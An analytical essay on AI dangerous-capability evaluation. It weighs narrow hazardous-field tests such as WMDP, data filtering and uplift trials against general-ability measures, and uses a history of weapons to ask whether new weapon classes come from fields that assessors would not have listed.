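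A fatal error in a written protocol is less reassuring when an expert wrote it than when a novice did, because an expert who tried the protocol in a laboratory might find the error and fix it. To measure this, researchers would need to give experienced biologists real laboratory work with and without AI, preferably work that nobody has done before. METR considers such trials feasible but substantially harder. Experts are harder to recruit than students, success is harder to define when there is no established procedure, and the research needs closer supervision.

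It is also unclear whether helping novices or virologists adds more risk. There are far more novices, so a small uplift for them could add many potential attackers. Virologists have rarely wanted to attack anyone, but they start much closer to success.

The number of real threats depends on which users the developer worries about. A model that helps a virologist but not a student is a false alarm if the developer worries only about students, but a real threat if it also worries about virologists. Suppose that counting help to experts raised the number of threats among the 200 invented models from 4 to 40, with a quarter of them still in unlisted fields. Narrowing would then remove 64 false alarms and add 12 missed threats, so it would be worthwhile only if a missed threat mattered less than about five false alarms.

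## Whether a field score says more than general ability

Narrow measurement is worthwhile only if tests in hazardous fields flag different models from tests of general ability. If virology scores ranked models in the same order as general research scores, a developer could match any virology threshold with a general threshold that flagged the same models, with the same false alarms and missed threats. The choice of measure matters only for models that rank differently on the two kinds of test, such as one that is excellent at general research but knows little about viruses.

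The invented example of 200 models assumed that a virology exam flags a model that is brilliant at designing robots no more often than a harmless model. If skill in virology usually comes with general ability, the exam would flag more models that are dangerous in unlisted fields than the example assumed, but it would also flag more harmless models.

### WMDP and general ability in 2024

The best-known evidence that the two move together is now mainly of historical interest. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, investigated whether tests of AI safety really measure something separate from general ability. One of the tests was WMDP, the multiple-choice exam on weapon-related knowledge. Their method had three steps:

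1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They put the twelve tests on a common scale and found the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This one number, the "capabilities score", captured about 71% of the variation in the results.
3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by WMDP score, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation.

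If $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are $n$ models without ties, Spearman's correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The correlation equals 1 if the rankings are identical and is close to 0 if they are unrelated. Ren and colleagues count hazardous knowledge as a bad result, so they report negative correlations for WMDP. The table reverses the sign, so a high number means more capable models knew more.

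| Part of WMDP | Correlation with general ability | Correlation with computing power used in training | How often a broad and a narrow alarm would agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 | 85% |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 | 81% |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 | 84% |

The last column is a calculation from the first set of correlations, not a result from the study. It assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that each alarm flags the top half of models, in which case

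$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\left(2\sin\frac{\pi\rho}{6}\right)$$

If the narrow alarm used a biology exam, it would disagree with the broad alarm on roughly one model in seven, compared with half of the models for two unrelated alarms by chance.

These are high correlations. The ordinary tests correlated with each other at only 0.675 on average, and the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 0.815. The first comparison makes WMDP's correlation look a little stronger than it should, because a combination of twelve tests is less noisy than any one of them. Still, a developer in 2024 could have made a good guess at a model's WMDP score from its ordinary test scores, without asking it any questions about weapons.

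The link between field scores and general ability is probably weaker among today's leading models. The study covered a wide range of models, from one with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to one hundreds of times larger. Similarly, a child's age predicts reading ability very well across a whole school, but much less well within one class. Assessors mostly have to compare models that are close in ability.

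The design of WMDP may also have strengthened the link. It is a multiple-choice exam, as are several of the twelve ordinary tests, so some models may have been better at that format. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) explain in *The WMDP Benchmark* that they removed sensitive information and asked about knowledge that is close to the hazardous kind or leads up to it. This made the exam safe to publish, but presumably also more like an ordinary science exam. Li and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working plan.

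### Strong models with different skills

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared seven models from 2025 in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, all seven scored between 85.5% and 90.2%. On Cybench, a hacking test, they scored between 16.7% and 73.5%. OpenAI's gpt-oss had the lowest MMLU-Pro score and the second-highest Cybench score.

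CAISI also gave the models a second hacking test, CVE-Bench, and a programming test, SWE-bench Verified. Those two tests ranked the seven models almost identically, with a correlation of about 0.9. Hacking ability therefore followed programming ability much more closely than it followed general knowledge, which makes the earlier result weaker evidence for a separate hacking skill than it first appears. Whether a field score adds anything depends partly on which general test an assessor compares it with.

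Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, is a clearer example of a field score that didn't match general ability. Fortune (2026) described it as bringing Chinese AI to around the level of Anthropic's Fable. In British and American government tests, however, it scored 32.2% on exploiting software flaws, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 steps on average and the leading US models 28.5, according to TechInformed. A warning based on general ability would have treated K3 much like those models, despite the large difference in hacking test results.

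The Decoder links the gap to an accusation by Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's best answers. If that is true, K3 may have learned little about subjects on which Fable refuses to help. The gap might then close as soon as Moonshot trained the model further. Deliberately removing a field from the training data would test more directly whether general ability makes up for its absence.

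### Removing viruses from the training data

Developers of biological models have already tried leaving out training data as a safeguard. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The makers of ESM3, a model that designs proteins, left out viral proteins. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, a review by Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), reports that both models did noticeably worse on tasks about viruses. Further training on the missing kind of data restored some of Evo 2's ability, but nobody knows how good the model would have been without the removal.

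In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment. They trained protein models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein, and the researchers scored the predictions by their correlation with laboratory measurements. The table shows how much that correlation improved from the smallest model to the largest.

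| Test proteins | Improvement with viral data | Improvement without viral data | Share of the improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 | 36% |
| Other | 0.23 | 0.23 | 99% |

General skill with proteins made up for about a third of what the viral data would have added, although the 95% range is wide, from 13% to 60%. At these sizes, making the models larger did not close the remaining gap. Removing the viral data hurt the larger models more than the smaller ones, because the models with viral data improved faster as they grew.

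Most of the loss within virology came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while scores for some other families barely changed. The two largest models also lost less ability to predict whether a viral protein is stable than to predict how well it does its job, presumably because stability depends more on chemistry that is the same in every organism. An average virology score can hide these differences, which is another reason to test abilities individually, as Pannu and colleagues suggest.

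Maiwald and colleagues also restored nearly all of the lost performance with modest further training. A low field score is therefore most reassuring when the developer controls access to the model. If anyone can download and retrain the model, the score applies only to the version the assessor tested.

Experiments with language models support the same conclusion. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a model trained without certain biological texts scored well below an otherwise similar model on the biology part of WMDP. To check that it wasn't merely bad at multiple-choice tests, the researchers gave both models nearly 99,000 multiple-choice practice documents, none of them about hazardous biology. Each model gained only about two percentage points, so the gap remained. The filtered model had not inferred the missing facts from its other knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues also cite two studies of language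 models with up to 5 billion parameters, in which larger models again lost more from filtering.

Bloomfield and colleagues use evidence of this kind to argue for restricting a small part of biological data. They acknowledge assuming that a model needs data about a subject to become good at it. Some models already predict how well viruses will do from genetic sequences, without experimental data on what the viruses can do. If models learn to generalize well enough from limited data, the proposal would need revision, and so would the case for treating each field as a separate ability.

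### Removing hacking from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October 2026 and shows how much a model can do after such a removal. Its hacking ability rose steadily as Moonshot trained it further. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced this rise to security material in its general training data and to security exercises. For the public release, the company removed both and kept the general programming tasks. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

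Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Despite the removal, K3.1 Pro gained 47.7 percentage points over K3, which is 83% of the 57.2 points it would have gained otherwise. The protein models kept 36% of their improvement. The removal looks more effective if one counts failures, because it doubled the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5% to 19%. It also moved Moonshot's model from first place to third in this table. But an assessor who expected the removal to make the model weak at hacking would have been badly wrong.

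The two experiments are less contradictory than they seem. Finding a flaw in a program mostly requires understanding the program, and Moonshot deliberately kept the programming tasks. Each task also included the source code and a hint for the model to reason from, whereas a multiple-choice question about an obscure fact offers no such help.

The removal also came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. Maiwald and colleagues, by contrast, removed viral proteins before training began. Size may matter too, since K3.1 Pro has about a thousand times as many parameters as the largest protein model. But the protein experiments don't suggest that larger models need the missing data less.

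Field scores seem most likely to differ from general ability when a task depends on specific facts or data that a model cannot get elsewhere. They track general ability more closely when a model can reason its way to the answer using ordinary skills. Most weapons work presumably requires both specialized knowledge and general reasoning. As models get better at reasoning, gaps in their knowledge may provide less protection than they did in 2024, especially if the models can search the internet.

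### One model and four kinds of weapon

WMDP measures knowledge, and Moonshot's test measures what a model can do alone. Uplift may vary between fields differently from either. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, reports one of the largest trials so far. In it, 527 people with little relevant training wrote plans for a fictional attacker to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material.

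In each field, the researchers divided the participants into three groups of 35 to 49 people. The first group had only the internet. The second had an unreleased AI model from the start. The third planned with the internet on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second day. The researchers could therefore measure how much the model helped people write new plans and improve existing ones.

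Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved the model. The researchers counted uplift as material only if both new and revised plans improved by an amount that was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale.

| Field | Plans for which experts rated the model's guidance as expert-level | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
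| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The researchers had set the warning level at expert-level guidance in 10% of plans, and all four fields exceeded it. If the developer had relied on this sign alone, three of the four warnings would have been false by the trial's standard for uplift. Even a much stricter cutoff would not have separated the chemical field from the radiological one, because their percentages were almost identical.

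The paper concludes that general benchmarks alone cannot predict where uplift will appear, and that assessors must test each field separately. The trial cannot establish the first conclusion because it involved only one model. To find out whether general scores predict uplift, researchers would have to repeat the trial with several models of different ability.

The researchers also did not compare the four fields under equal conditions. They required participants in the radiological group to have taken a relevant college course, but set no minimum for the nuclear group, which also had a very different scenario. With fewer than 50 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed moderate uplift in the other three fields. A significant result in one field but not another does not show that the two fields differ. Since nobody carried out the plans, the grades are experts' predictions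 of what would have worked.

Even if the differences between fields are real, they are compatible with the high correlations from 2024. A model's help with every kind of weapon could rise with its general ability but become serious at a different level of ability for each. A general score would then be useful only after someone had found those levels by testing in each field.

The trial also shows how a warning about one field can be useful in practice. The developer added training against radiological misuse and updated its filters. When the researchers retested the model, it no longer exceeded their thresholds.

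### Can biology stand in for chemistry?

OpenAI uses biology tests as a proxy for chemistry, at both its High and Critical levels, because biological threats could be more severe. This can lead to extra caution. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks, it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it still activated the safeguards for the whole biological and chemical category.

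Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, object that pandemic viruses "are not an adequate proxy for other threats". They point out that making and using chemical weapons, improvised explosives or biological agents that do not spread involves entirely different technical steps from making a virus, so they want a separate test for each. They add that smaller attacks could still kill many people, and that someone who uses AI to explore a chemical attack today may be preparing for a biological one.

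OpenAI's reason explains why it tests biology first, but it doesn't show that biology scores predict chemistry scores, since severity has nothing to do with whether a model learns the two subjects together. The objection about different steps is also incomplete, because the differences matter most if the steps require abilities that models don't acquire at the same time. French and Italian, for example, have different words, but a language model trained on the whole internet will probably be good at both.

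The correlations that Ren and colleagues found place limits on how far apart the two fields could have been in 2024. If biology and chemistry scores correlate with general ability at $\rho_B$ and $\rho_C$, their correlation with each other has to lie within

$$\rho_B\rho_C \pm \sqrt{(1-\rho_B^2)(1-\rho_C^2)} = 0.71 \pm 0.28$$

That means the correlation between biology and chemistry scores is between 0.43 and 0.99. If general ability were the only link between the two fields, it would be 0.71. At that level, biology scores help predict chemistry scores, but the predictions will sometimes be wrong.

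More recent evidence is thin. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives WMDP scores for four models, which came in the same order in both fields:

| Model | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 76.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 65.9% |
| Code World Model | 78.1% | 64.6% |

Qwen3-Coder was about 3 points behind gpt-oss-120b in biology but more than 7 behind in chemistry. The chemistry scores have margins of error over 4 points, so the wider gap there could be partly chance.

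Even a perfect match in ranking would not show that a field score adds nothing to general ability, because chemical help could become dangerous at a lower level of general ability than biological help. The uplift trial gives some reason to worry about this, since biology showed the least uplift of the four fields, while in chemistry the model came close to the threshold for help with the practical, nonscientific parts of revised plans. If other models follow the same pattern, a warning based on biology will come too late for chemistry. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, on the blog osint4cbrne, describes this risk as a chemical curve rising unnoticed beneath a combined alarm.

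Testing biology in place of chemistry makes more sense when the tests are expensive. Laboratory trials are slow and costly, so a developer may have to choose one field. The chemistry part of WMDP is an automated exam that costs very little by comparison. OpenAI could run exams like this on every major model and look for chemistry scores higher than the biology results would predict. Only such a score would then require a chemical uplift trial.

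A measure of general ability cannot replace a field score for specialized models. A model trained only on small molecules could be excellent at designing poisons but useless for work on viruses.

### What this means for unlisted fields

If biology scores are an uncertain guide to ability in chemistry, they are probably a worse guide to ability in robotics or materials science, which have less in common with biology. No published study seems to have measured how well scores in virology or toxicology predict ability in fields not listed as hazardous. Such a study would be fairly easy to do, though it would not show where any danger begins. Researchers could give thirty models ordinary exams in a dozen sciences alongside the existing hazard tests and calculate the correlations, preferably analyzing the leading models separately.

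Until someone does this, an assessor can at least check what a model was trained on. If a general-purpose model trained on text about every subject still does badly in virology, toxicology and explosives, it is probably not exceptionally good at inventing weapons in some other science. The same results would be almost no evidence of this for a model trained only to control robots. METR's template for less capable developers already includes a question about whether a model has had special training on chemical or biological data, and assessors could extend that question to every science.

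Removing a listed field from the training data makes a model's score in that field a poor guide to its other abilities. A virology score is evidence of robotics ability only because the two abilities usually rise together, and removing the virology data breaks that link. In the protein experiment, the largest model lost much of its skill with viruses but was as good as before with other proteins. A general-purpose model with the same treatment could score low enough to pass its virology test and remain just as able to help design a drone.

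Each time developers make a model safer in a listed field, they therefore risk making narrow tests less informative about unlisted ones. They can avoid some of this by also testing a version from before the removal, as Moonshot did. The released model's score of 81% describes what people can do with its hacking skills, while the earlier version's 90.5% better indicates how strong the underlying model is, and so how carefully someone should check what else it can do.

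## Where new classes of weapon have come from

The history of weapons gives a rough estimate of how often they come from unlisted fields, and so of how much a measure limited to listed fields would miss. If new kinds of weapon have nearly always come from fields that people already considered dangerous, such a measure would miss little.

One way to test this approach is to imagine an assessor listing the hazardous sciences ten years before each new weapon appeared, and to ask whether she would have included the science that led to it. She would have needed to consult whoever noticed the danger early, so it also matters who that was. The time between the discovery and the weapon shows how long she would have had to correct a mistake.

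### Poison gas and nerve agents

German troops released chlorine near Ypres, Belgium, on April 22, 1915, beginning large-scale gas warfare. The chemist Fritz Haber led the work, and Germany's dye companies supplied the gas, which they already made in bulk. The Swedish chemist Carl Wilhelm Scheele had first produced chlorine in 1774.

An assessor in 1905 should have known to consider poisons. The British chemist Lyon Playfair had proposed gas shells in 1854, during the Crimean War, and in 1899 governments meeting at The Hague had agreed not to use shells that spread suffocating gas. But she might well have overlooked the dye industry, which could produce gas by the ton.

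The first nerve agent that an army adopted came from a search for insecticides. Gerhard Schrader made the compound in December 1936 at the German company IG Farben, and it soon sickened him and an assistant. German law required companies to report inventions with military uses, so the army learned of it within months. A factory was producing it by 1942.

It is debatable whether a 1932 list of hazardous fields would have covered Schrader's insecticide research. The list would certainly have included toxicology, which is close to insecticide research because both study how chemicals poison living things. A toxicology exam would probably have picked out a chemist with Schrader's skills. But an assessor who watched only the laboratories that studied poison gas would have missed his work. The Allies did not understand what Germany had until they captured its shells in 1945. In the early 1950s,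 pesticide research at the British company ICI led to a second family of nerve agents.

It is also debatable whether nerve agents were a new class of weapon. Armies had used poison gas since 1915, so the first nerve agent was arguably only a new agent within an existing class.

### Nuclear weapons

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were in Berlin studying what happens to uranium when neutrons hit it, and they got a result they could not explain. Over Christmas, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process Frisch named fission. The United States tested the first nuclear bomb in July 1945, six and a half years later.

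A list of hazardous scientific fields drawn up in 1935 would almost certainly have left out nuclear physics. Ernest Rutherford, the field's most famous experimenter, had dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933. A few people disagreed. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction that same year, and later assigned a patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot raised the prospect of explosive chain reactions in his Nobel lecture in December 1935. H. G. Wells had written about "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel, which Szilard had read.

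Nuclear weapons are the best historical argument for looking beyond the listed fields, but they are an imperfect example because people had imagined them decades before anyone discovered fission. But those early ideas would not have helped the assessor much. If she had asked a dozen physicists in 1935, most would probably have agreed with Rutherford. To include nuclear physics, she would have had to trust a novelist and a refugee without a permanent job over the leading authority.

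### Malicious software

In 1971 Bob Thomas, an engineer at the American company BBN, wrote a harmless experimental program that moved from one computer to another. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread much faster than he intended and disrupted a large part of the early internet. In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a program that had sabotaged the machines Iran used to enrich uranium.

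If the first weapon was Stuxnet, the assessor would have drawn up her list in 2000, when governments already worried about attacks on power grids and banks, and she would have included computer security. If the Morris program counts as a weapon, she would have drawn up her list of relevant sciences in 1978. It would probably not have mentioned self-spreading programs, although Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, had warned in 1967 that computers with many users were insecure. Stuxnet came 39 years after the first experiment, and the Morris program came 17 years after it.

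### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules. Louis Pasteur showed in 1848 that molecules can come in left- and right-handed forms, as The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* recounts, and chemists have made mirror-image molecules for decades. Chemists hope to use these molecules in drugs that last longer because the body can't easily break them down. According to Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, the idea of mirror life grew out of this mostly harmless research.

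In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror organisms, and published their reasons in a 299-page technical report. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* gives their number as 38. Many worked in synthetic biology or on mirror-image molecules, and others came from immunology, ecology and biosecurity. According to The Straits Times, several had regarded creating a mirror organism as a long-term scientific goal until their own analysis changed their minds.

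A list of hazardous fields made in 2014, ten years before the warning, would have included synthetic biology but surely not the chemistry of mirror-image drugs. However, the journalist John Bohannon had already written about the danger in *Wired* in 2010.

The scientists estimated in 2024 that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates 10 to 30 years. Although these estimates seem to leave plenty of time to update a list, RAND's *Mirror Life* argues that the usual approach of watching a technology develop and then managing its harms would fail here. Once one such organism existed, the knowledge of how to reproduce and modify it could spread quickly. The RAND strategy described in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* adds that there are few reliable early warning signs.

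Mirror bacteria are an awkward example of a weapon, because a scientist could cause a disaster with them without wanting to hurt anyone. The RAND strategy mentions people who might want a controllable biological weapon, but also people who don't believe the warnings or think they can contain the risk.

### How many would a list have missed?

The table puts the five cases side by side. The dates in the second column determine when the imaginary assessor draws up her list.

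| Case | First weapon | Would a list from ten years earlier have held the field? | Who saw the danger early | From discovery to weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas | 1915 | Yes | Lyon Playfair, chemist, 1854 | 141 years |
| Nerve agents | 1942 | Yes, if toxicology covers insecticides | Gerhard Schrader, the discoverer, by early 1937 | About 6 years |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Almost certainly not | H. G. Wells, novelist, 1914; Leo Szilard, physicist, 1933 | 6.5 years |
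| Malicious software | 1988 or 2010 | Probably not for 1988, yes for 2010 | Willis Ware, computer scientist, 1967 | 17 or 39 years |
| Mirror bacteria | None (warning in 2024) | Synthetic biology yes, mirror-image chemistry no | John Bohannon, journalist, 2010; 38 scientists, 2024 | Not built |

On a generous reading, the lists would have missed only nuclear weapons, one case in five. On a strict reading, they would also have missed insecticide research, early malicious software and mirror-image chemistry, which makes four in five. In the invented example of 200 models, narrowing paid only if a missed threat was less bad than a certain number of false alarms. With a share $q$ of threats from unlisted fields, that number is

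$$\frac{19.6}{0.1 + 0.8q} \approx \begin{cases} 75 & \text{if } q = 0.2 \\ 26 & \text{if } q = 0.8 \end{cases}$$

People who agree on every historical fact could therefore differ by a factor of nearly three in their assessments of narrow measurement, only because they define "toxicology" or "biology" differently. An assessor can reduce this disagreement by defining the fields broadly when she writes her tests. If her toxicology exam includes pesticides, the strict reading of Schrader's case no longer applies. Broader definitions would not have helped with uranium, which no sensible definition of toxicology would include.

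In all five cases, somebody who worked in the field saw the danger early. This supports including scientists from unlisted fields in an open-ended expert review. Szilard would have quickly recognized the danger of fission, which a panel of toxicologists could not have helped with. But it is hard to tell a Szilard from the many scientists whose alarming theories turn out to be wrong. Experts can also miss a real danger, as Rutherford did when he dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms.

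### Two attempts to trace inventions to their origins

Five famous stories are weak evidence, but in the 1960s two US government agencies tried a more systematic approach. They wanted to know which research deserved funding, not which fields were hazardous. They asked whether useful inventions come from directed research, which aims at a practical goal, or from undirected research, which aims only at understanding nature. The answer matters for the choice of measure because directed weapons research mostly takes place in fields that an assessor would think to list, while undirected research can take place in any field.

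The Defense Department went first. For the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project Hindsight* (1969), teams of military and civilian specialists examined 20 pieces of equipment, including missiles, torpedoes, sea mines, a howitzer and a transport aircraft. Each team proceeded roughly as follows:

1. It compared the system with older equipment that did the same job, and looked for science or technology that the older equipment had not used.
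2. It asked the engineers where each new idea had come from, and then asked the people they named, until it reached whoever had the idea first.
3. It recorded each step as an "event", which ran from a new idea to the first demonstration that the idea could work.

The teams found 710 events. They had about three months for each system, and the director estimated that a more exhaustive search would have found two or three times as many. The department had directly paid for more than 85% of the new knowledge, although industry and other agencies accounted for nearly 40% of the relevant research spending. Sherwin and Isenson (1967) classified 9% of the events as science and 91% as technology. Nearly 95% were motivated by a recognized defense need, and only about two of the 710 (0.3%) came from undirected science.

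The National Science Foundation funds a great deal of undirected research, so it had reason to want a second opinion. Its study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), traced five civilian innovations: the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, a magnetic material used in computer memories, and a laboratory technique for trapping unstable molecules. Researchers charted the main events behind each innovation and sorted them by purpose. About 70% of the events came from undirected research, and the study concluded that all five innovations originated in such research.

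| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| What it traced | 20 military systems, most of them improvements on older ones | Five new civilian innovations |
| How far back it looked | To 1945 | To the 1850s |
| Share of events from undirected research | 0.3% | About 70% |

The difference in time span is the usual explanation for the disagreement. *Project Hindsight* itself found that undirected research could take 20 years or more to reach a weapon, compared with about nine for directed basic research, so a study that stopped at 1945 was bound to miss much of it. The TRACES data make it possible to estimate how much this matters. Twenty years before the innovations, 70% of the undirected events had already happened, as had 38% of the directed ones. A 20-year limit would therefore have left 30% of the first group and 62% of the second. If the remaining 30% of all events had thinned out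 like the directed ones, the undirected share would have fallen to

$$\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.30 \times 0.62} = \frac{0.210}{0.396} \approx 53\%$$

A shorter time span would have cut the share from 70% to about half, still far above 0.3%, so something else must explain most of the gap.

The two studies probably disagree partly because they defined undirected research differently. Each TRACES team decided for itself what counted as undirected, whereas Project Hindsight used stricter categories. Both studies also counted events without weighting them by importance, so the transistor could count for no more than a slightly better torpedo part, even though modern missiles would be impossible without it. Each agency also reached the conclusion that suited its budget, which is a reason to be a little suspicious of both.

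The choice of cases seems more important. Most of the military systems were improved versions of existing weapons, such as the Minuteman II missile, which replaced the Minuteman I. The engineers knew what they needed and looked for it. In 1900, by contrast, nobody knew enough to ask for a video recorder. Pirtle and Moore (2019), in *Where Does Innovation Come From?*, treat the two sets of findings as complementary for similar reasons.

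This difference closely matches the one between novel agents and novel weapon classes. If the Pentagon's Project Hindsight is a good guide to improved weapons, a new nerve agent will most likely come from people working on toxic chemicals, and narrow tests will cover the right field. But a new weapon class could begin in almost any field if TRACES is a good guide to new kinds of invention. Project Hindsight's report itself conceded that a search for new power sources probably would never have led to the atomic nucleus without Curie, Fermi and others. Two of the 20 systems it covered were nuclear warheads, but the teams had too little data on them to include them in every analysis.

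Neither study directly tested the point about weapon classes. TRACES included no weapons, and Project Hindsight traced even its nuclear warheads back only to 1945, by which time the bomb existed. The later *Enhancing Army Science and Technology* (Chait, Lyons and colleagues, 2007) had the same limitation because it drew on studies of a tank, an attack helicopter and two missiles, all familiar kinds of weapon.

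### Surprises from outsiders

Project Hindsight found that a significant number of the important scientific contributions came from outside the circle of recognized experts, which should worry supporters of lists. In the examples the investigators looked at more closely, the successful researcher had disagreed with colleagues about the right approach, left the group and found money elsewhere.

Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, examined a similar pattern with far more data: about 19.9 million biomedical papers, 541,000 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents. They built a statistical model of which subjects tend to appear together in a paper, and which journals tend to appear together in its references, then used it to estimate how unlikely each new paper's combination was. For example, a paper on heart disease would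 be unsurprising if it cited heart journals, but might be surprising if it relied on the physics of sand.

Surprising papers were much more likely to become hits, meaning the most cited 10% of papers from the same year. In biomedicine, nearly half of the most surprising papers were hits. Authors with varied careers and teams with varied backgrounds were somewhat more likely to produce hits. The strongest predictor was what Shi and Evans call an expedition, in which scientists from one field publish a solution to a problem in a distant one. About 35% of the boldest expeditions were hits, compared with 10% of all papers.

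If weapons followed the same pattern, testing single fields would be risky because it could miss dangerous ideas that arise only when somebody brings in a method from elsewhere. Such an idea might belong to neither virology nor toxicology. Exams rarely test for these connections, because an examiner would need to have already made the connection to write the question.

But inventors on expeditions were not significantly more likely to produce hit patents, apparently because inventors borrow from distant fields all the time. A weapon is closer to an invention than to a research paper. Shi and Evans also measured citations, which show influence rather than danger, and they studied only papers that had passed peer review. They leave open whether expeditions cause breakthroughs or whether unusually able scientists are more willing to go on them.

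Surprise would also be a poor warning sign, because the most surprising 1% of the biomedical papers would come to nearly 200,000, almost all of them presumably harmless. At most, the study is a reason for a residual check to include some problems that combine several fields, such as a task that requires both robotics and toxicology.

### Weapons that never arrived

Four of the five cases in the table are weapons that somebody built, so the table makes watching more fields look more useful than it would have been in practice. An assessor who took every prediction of a new weapon seriously would also have listed many fields that produced none.

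The hafnium bomb is the best-known recent example. In 1999 a team led by Carl Collins, a physicist at the University of Texas at Dallas, reported using a dental X-ray machine to release energy stored in a rare form of hafnium. If true, this might have led to a bomb far more powerful than conventional explosives but without nuclear fission. The Pentagon funded research on the idea and put it on its list of militarily critical technologies. In 2001 physicists from three US national laboratories reported that they had tried to reproduce the effect with a much stronger X-ray source and found nothing. Some officials stayed interested for a few more years, but no weapon followed.

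Other predicted weapons also failed to appear, though less money was spent on them. In 1999 the British Medical Association warned that weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups might become possible within about a decade, but none is known to have appeared. A 1977 treaty bans the use of the environment as a weapon, including artificial earthquakes, though no army has ever managed to attack anyone with an earthquake. Such warnings weren't foolish, and a treaty against an impossible weapon does little harm. But an assessor who had added a scientific field for each prediction would now be testing models on population genetics, seismology and nuclear spectroscopy. Every leading model would probably do well, which would raise alarms about weapons that don't exist.

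False alarms about new weapons are occasionally useful. In early 1935 Britain's Air Ministry asked the engineer Robert Watson-Watt whether radio waves could serve as a death ray. His assistant, Arnold Wilkins, calculated that they could not, but the two men suggested that radio might detect aircraft instead. Britain had a working chain of radar stations before the Second World War began.

The death ray and the hafnium bomb show that a small investigation can settle a doubtful idea without anyone having to stop doing physics. Wilkins needed a few calculations, and the hafnium team needed one careful experiment.

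Nobody seems to have compiled a full list of failed predictions that a field would produce a new class of weapon. Such a list would be more useful to AI assessors than another history of the Manhattan Project, because it would show how many fields they would have to watch for each one that did produce such a weapon. It is not yet clear whether mirror bacteria will belong on that list.

### Few cases, and a new kind of inventor

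Even if everyone agreed on how to code the five cases, they would be too few to show how often new classes of weapon come from unlisted fields. If they were a random sample and one of the five came from an unlisted field, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from under 1% to about 72%. They also aren't a random sample. People tell the story of fission partly because it was a surprise, and choosing less surprising weapons would make lists of hazardous fields look better.

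Adding the long-range rocket shows how unstable the count is. It grew largely out of the work of enthusiasts who wanted to travel to space. The Treaty of Versailles, which disarmed Germany after the First World War, limited its artillery and banned poison gas but did not mention rockets. Germany fired its first V-2 missiles at Paris and London in September 1944. This could be counted as another miss, but it could also be left out, because armies had used small rockets for centuries and propellant chemistry would have been on any list of hazardous fields.

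Hindsight also distorts the answers. Nuclear physics now seems the obvious omission in 1935, and Szilard is easy to remember because he was right. A fairer test would give historians descriptions of sciences as they stood at the time, including some that never led to weapons, and ask them to choose which to list without knowing what happened next. That would be difficult with fission, which every historian has heard of, but it might work with less famous technologies.

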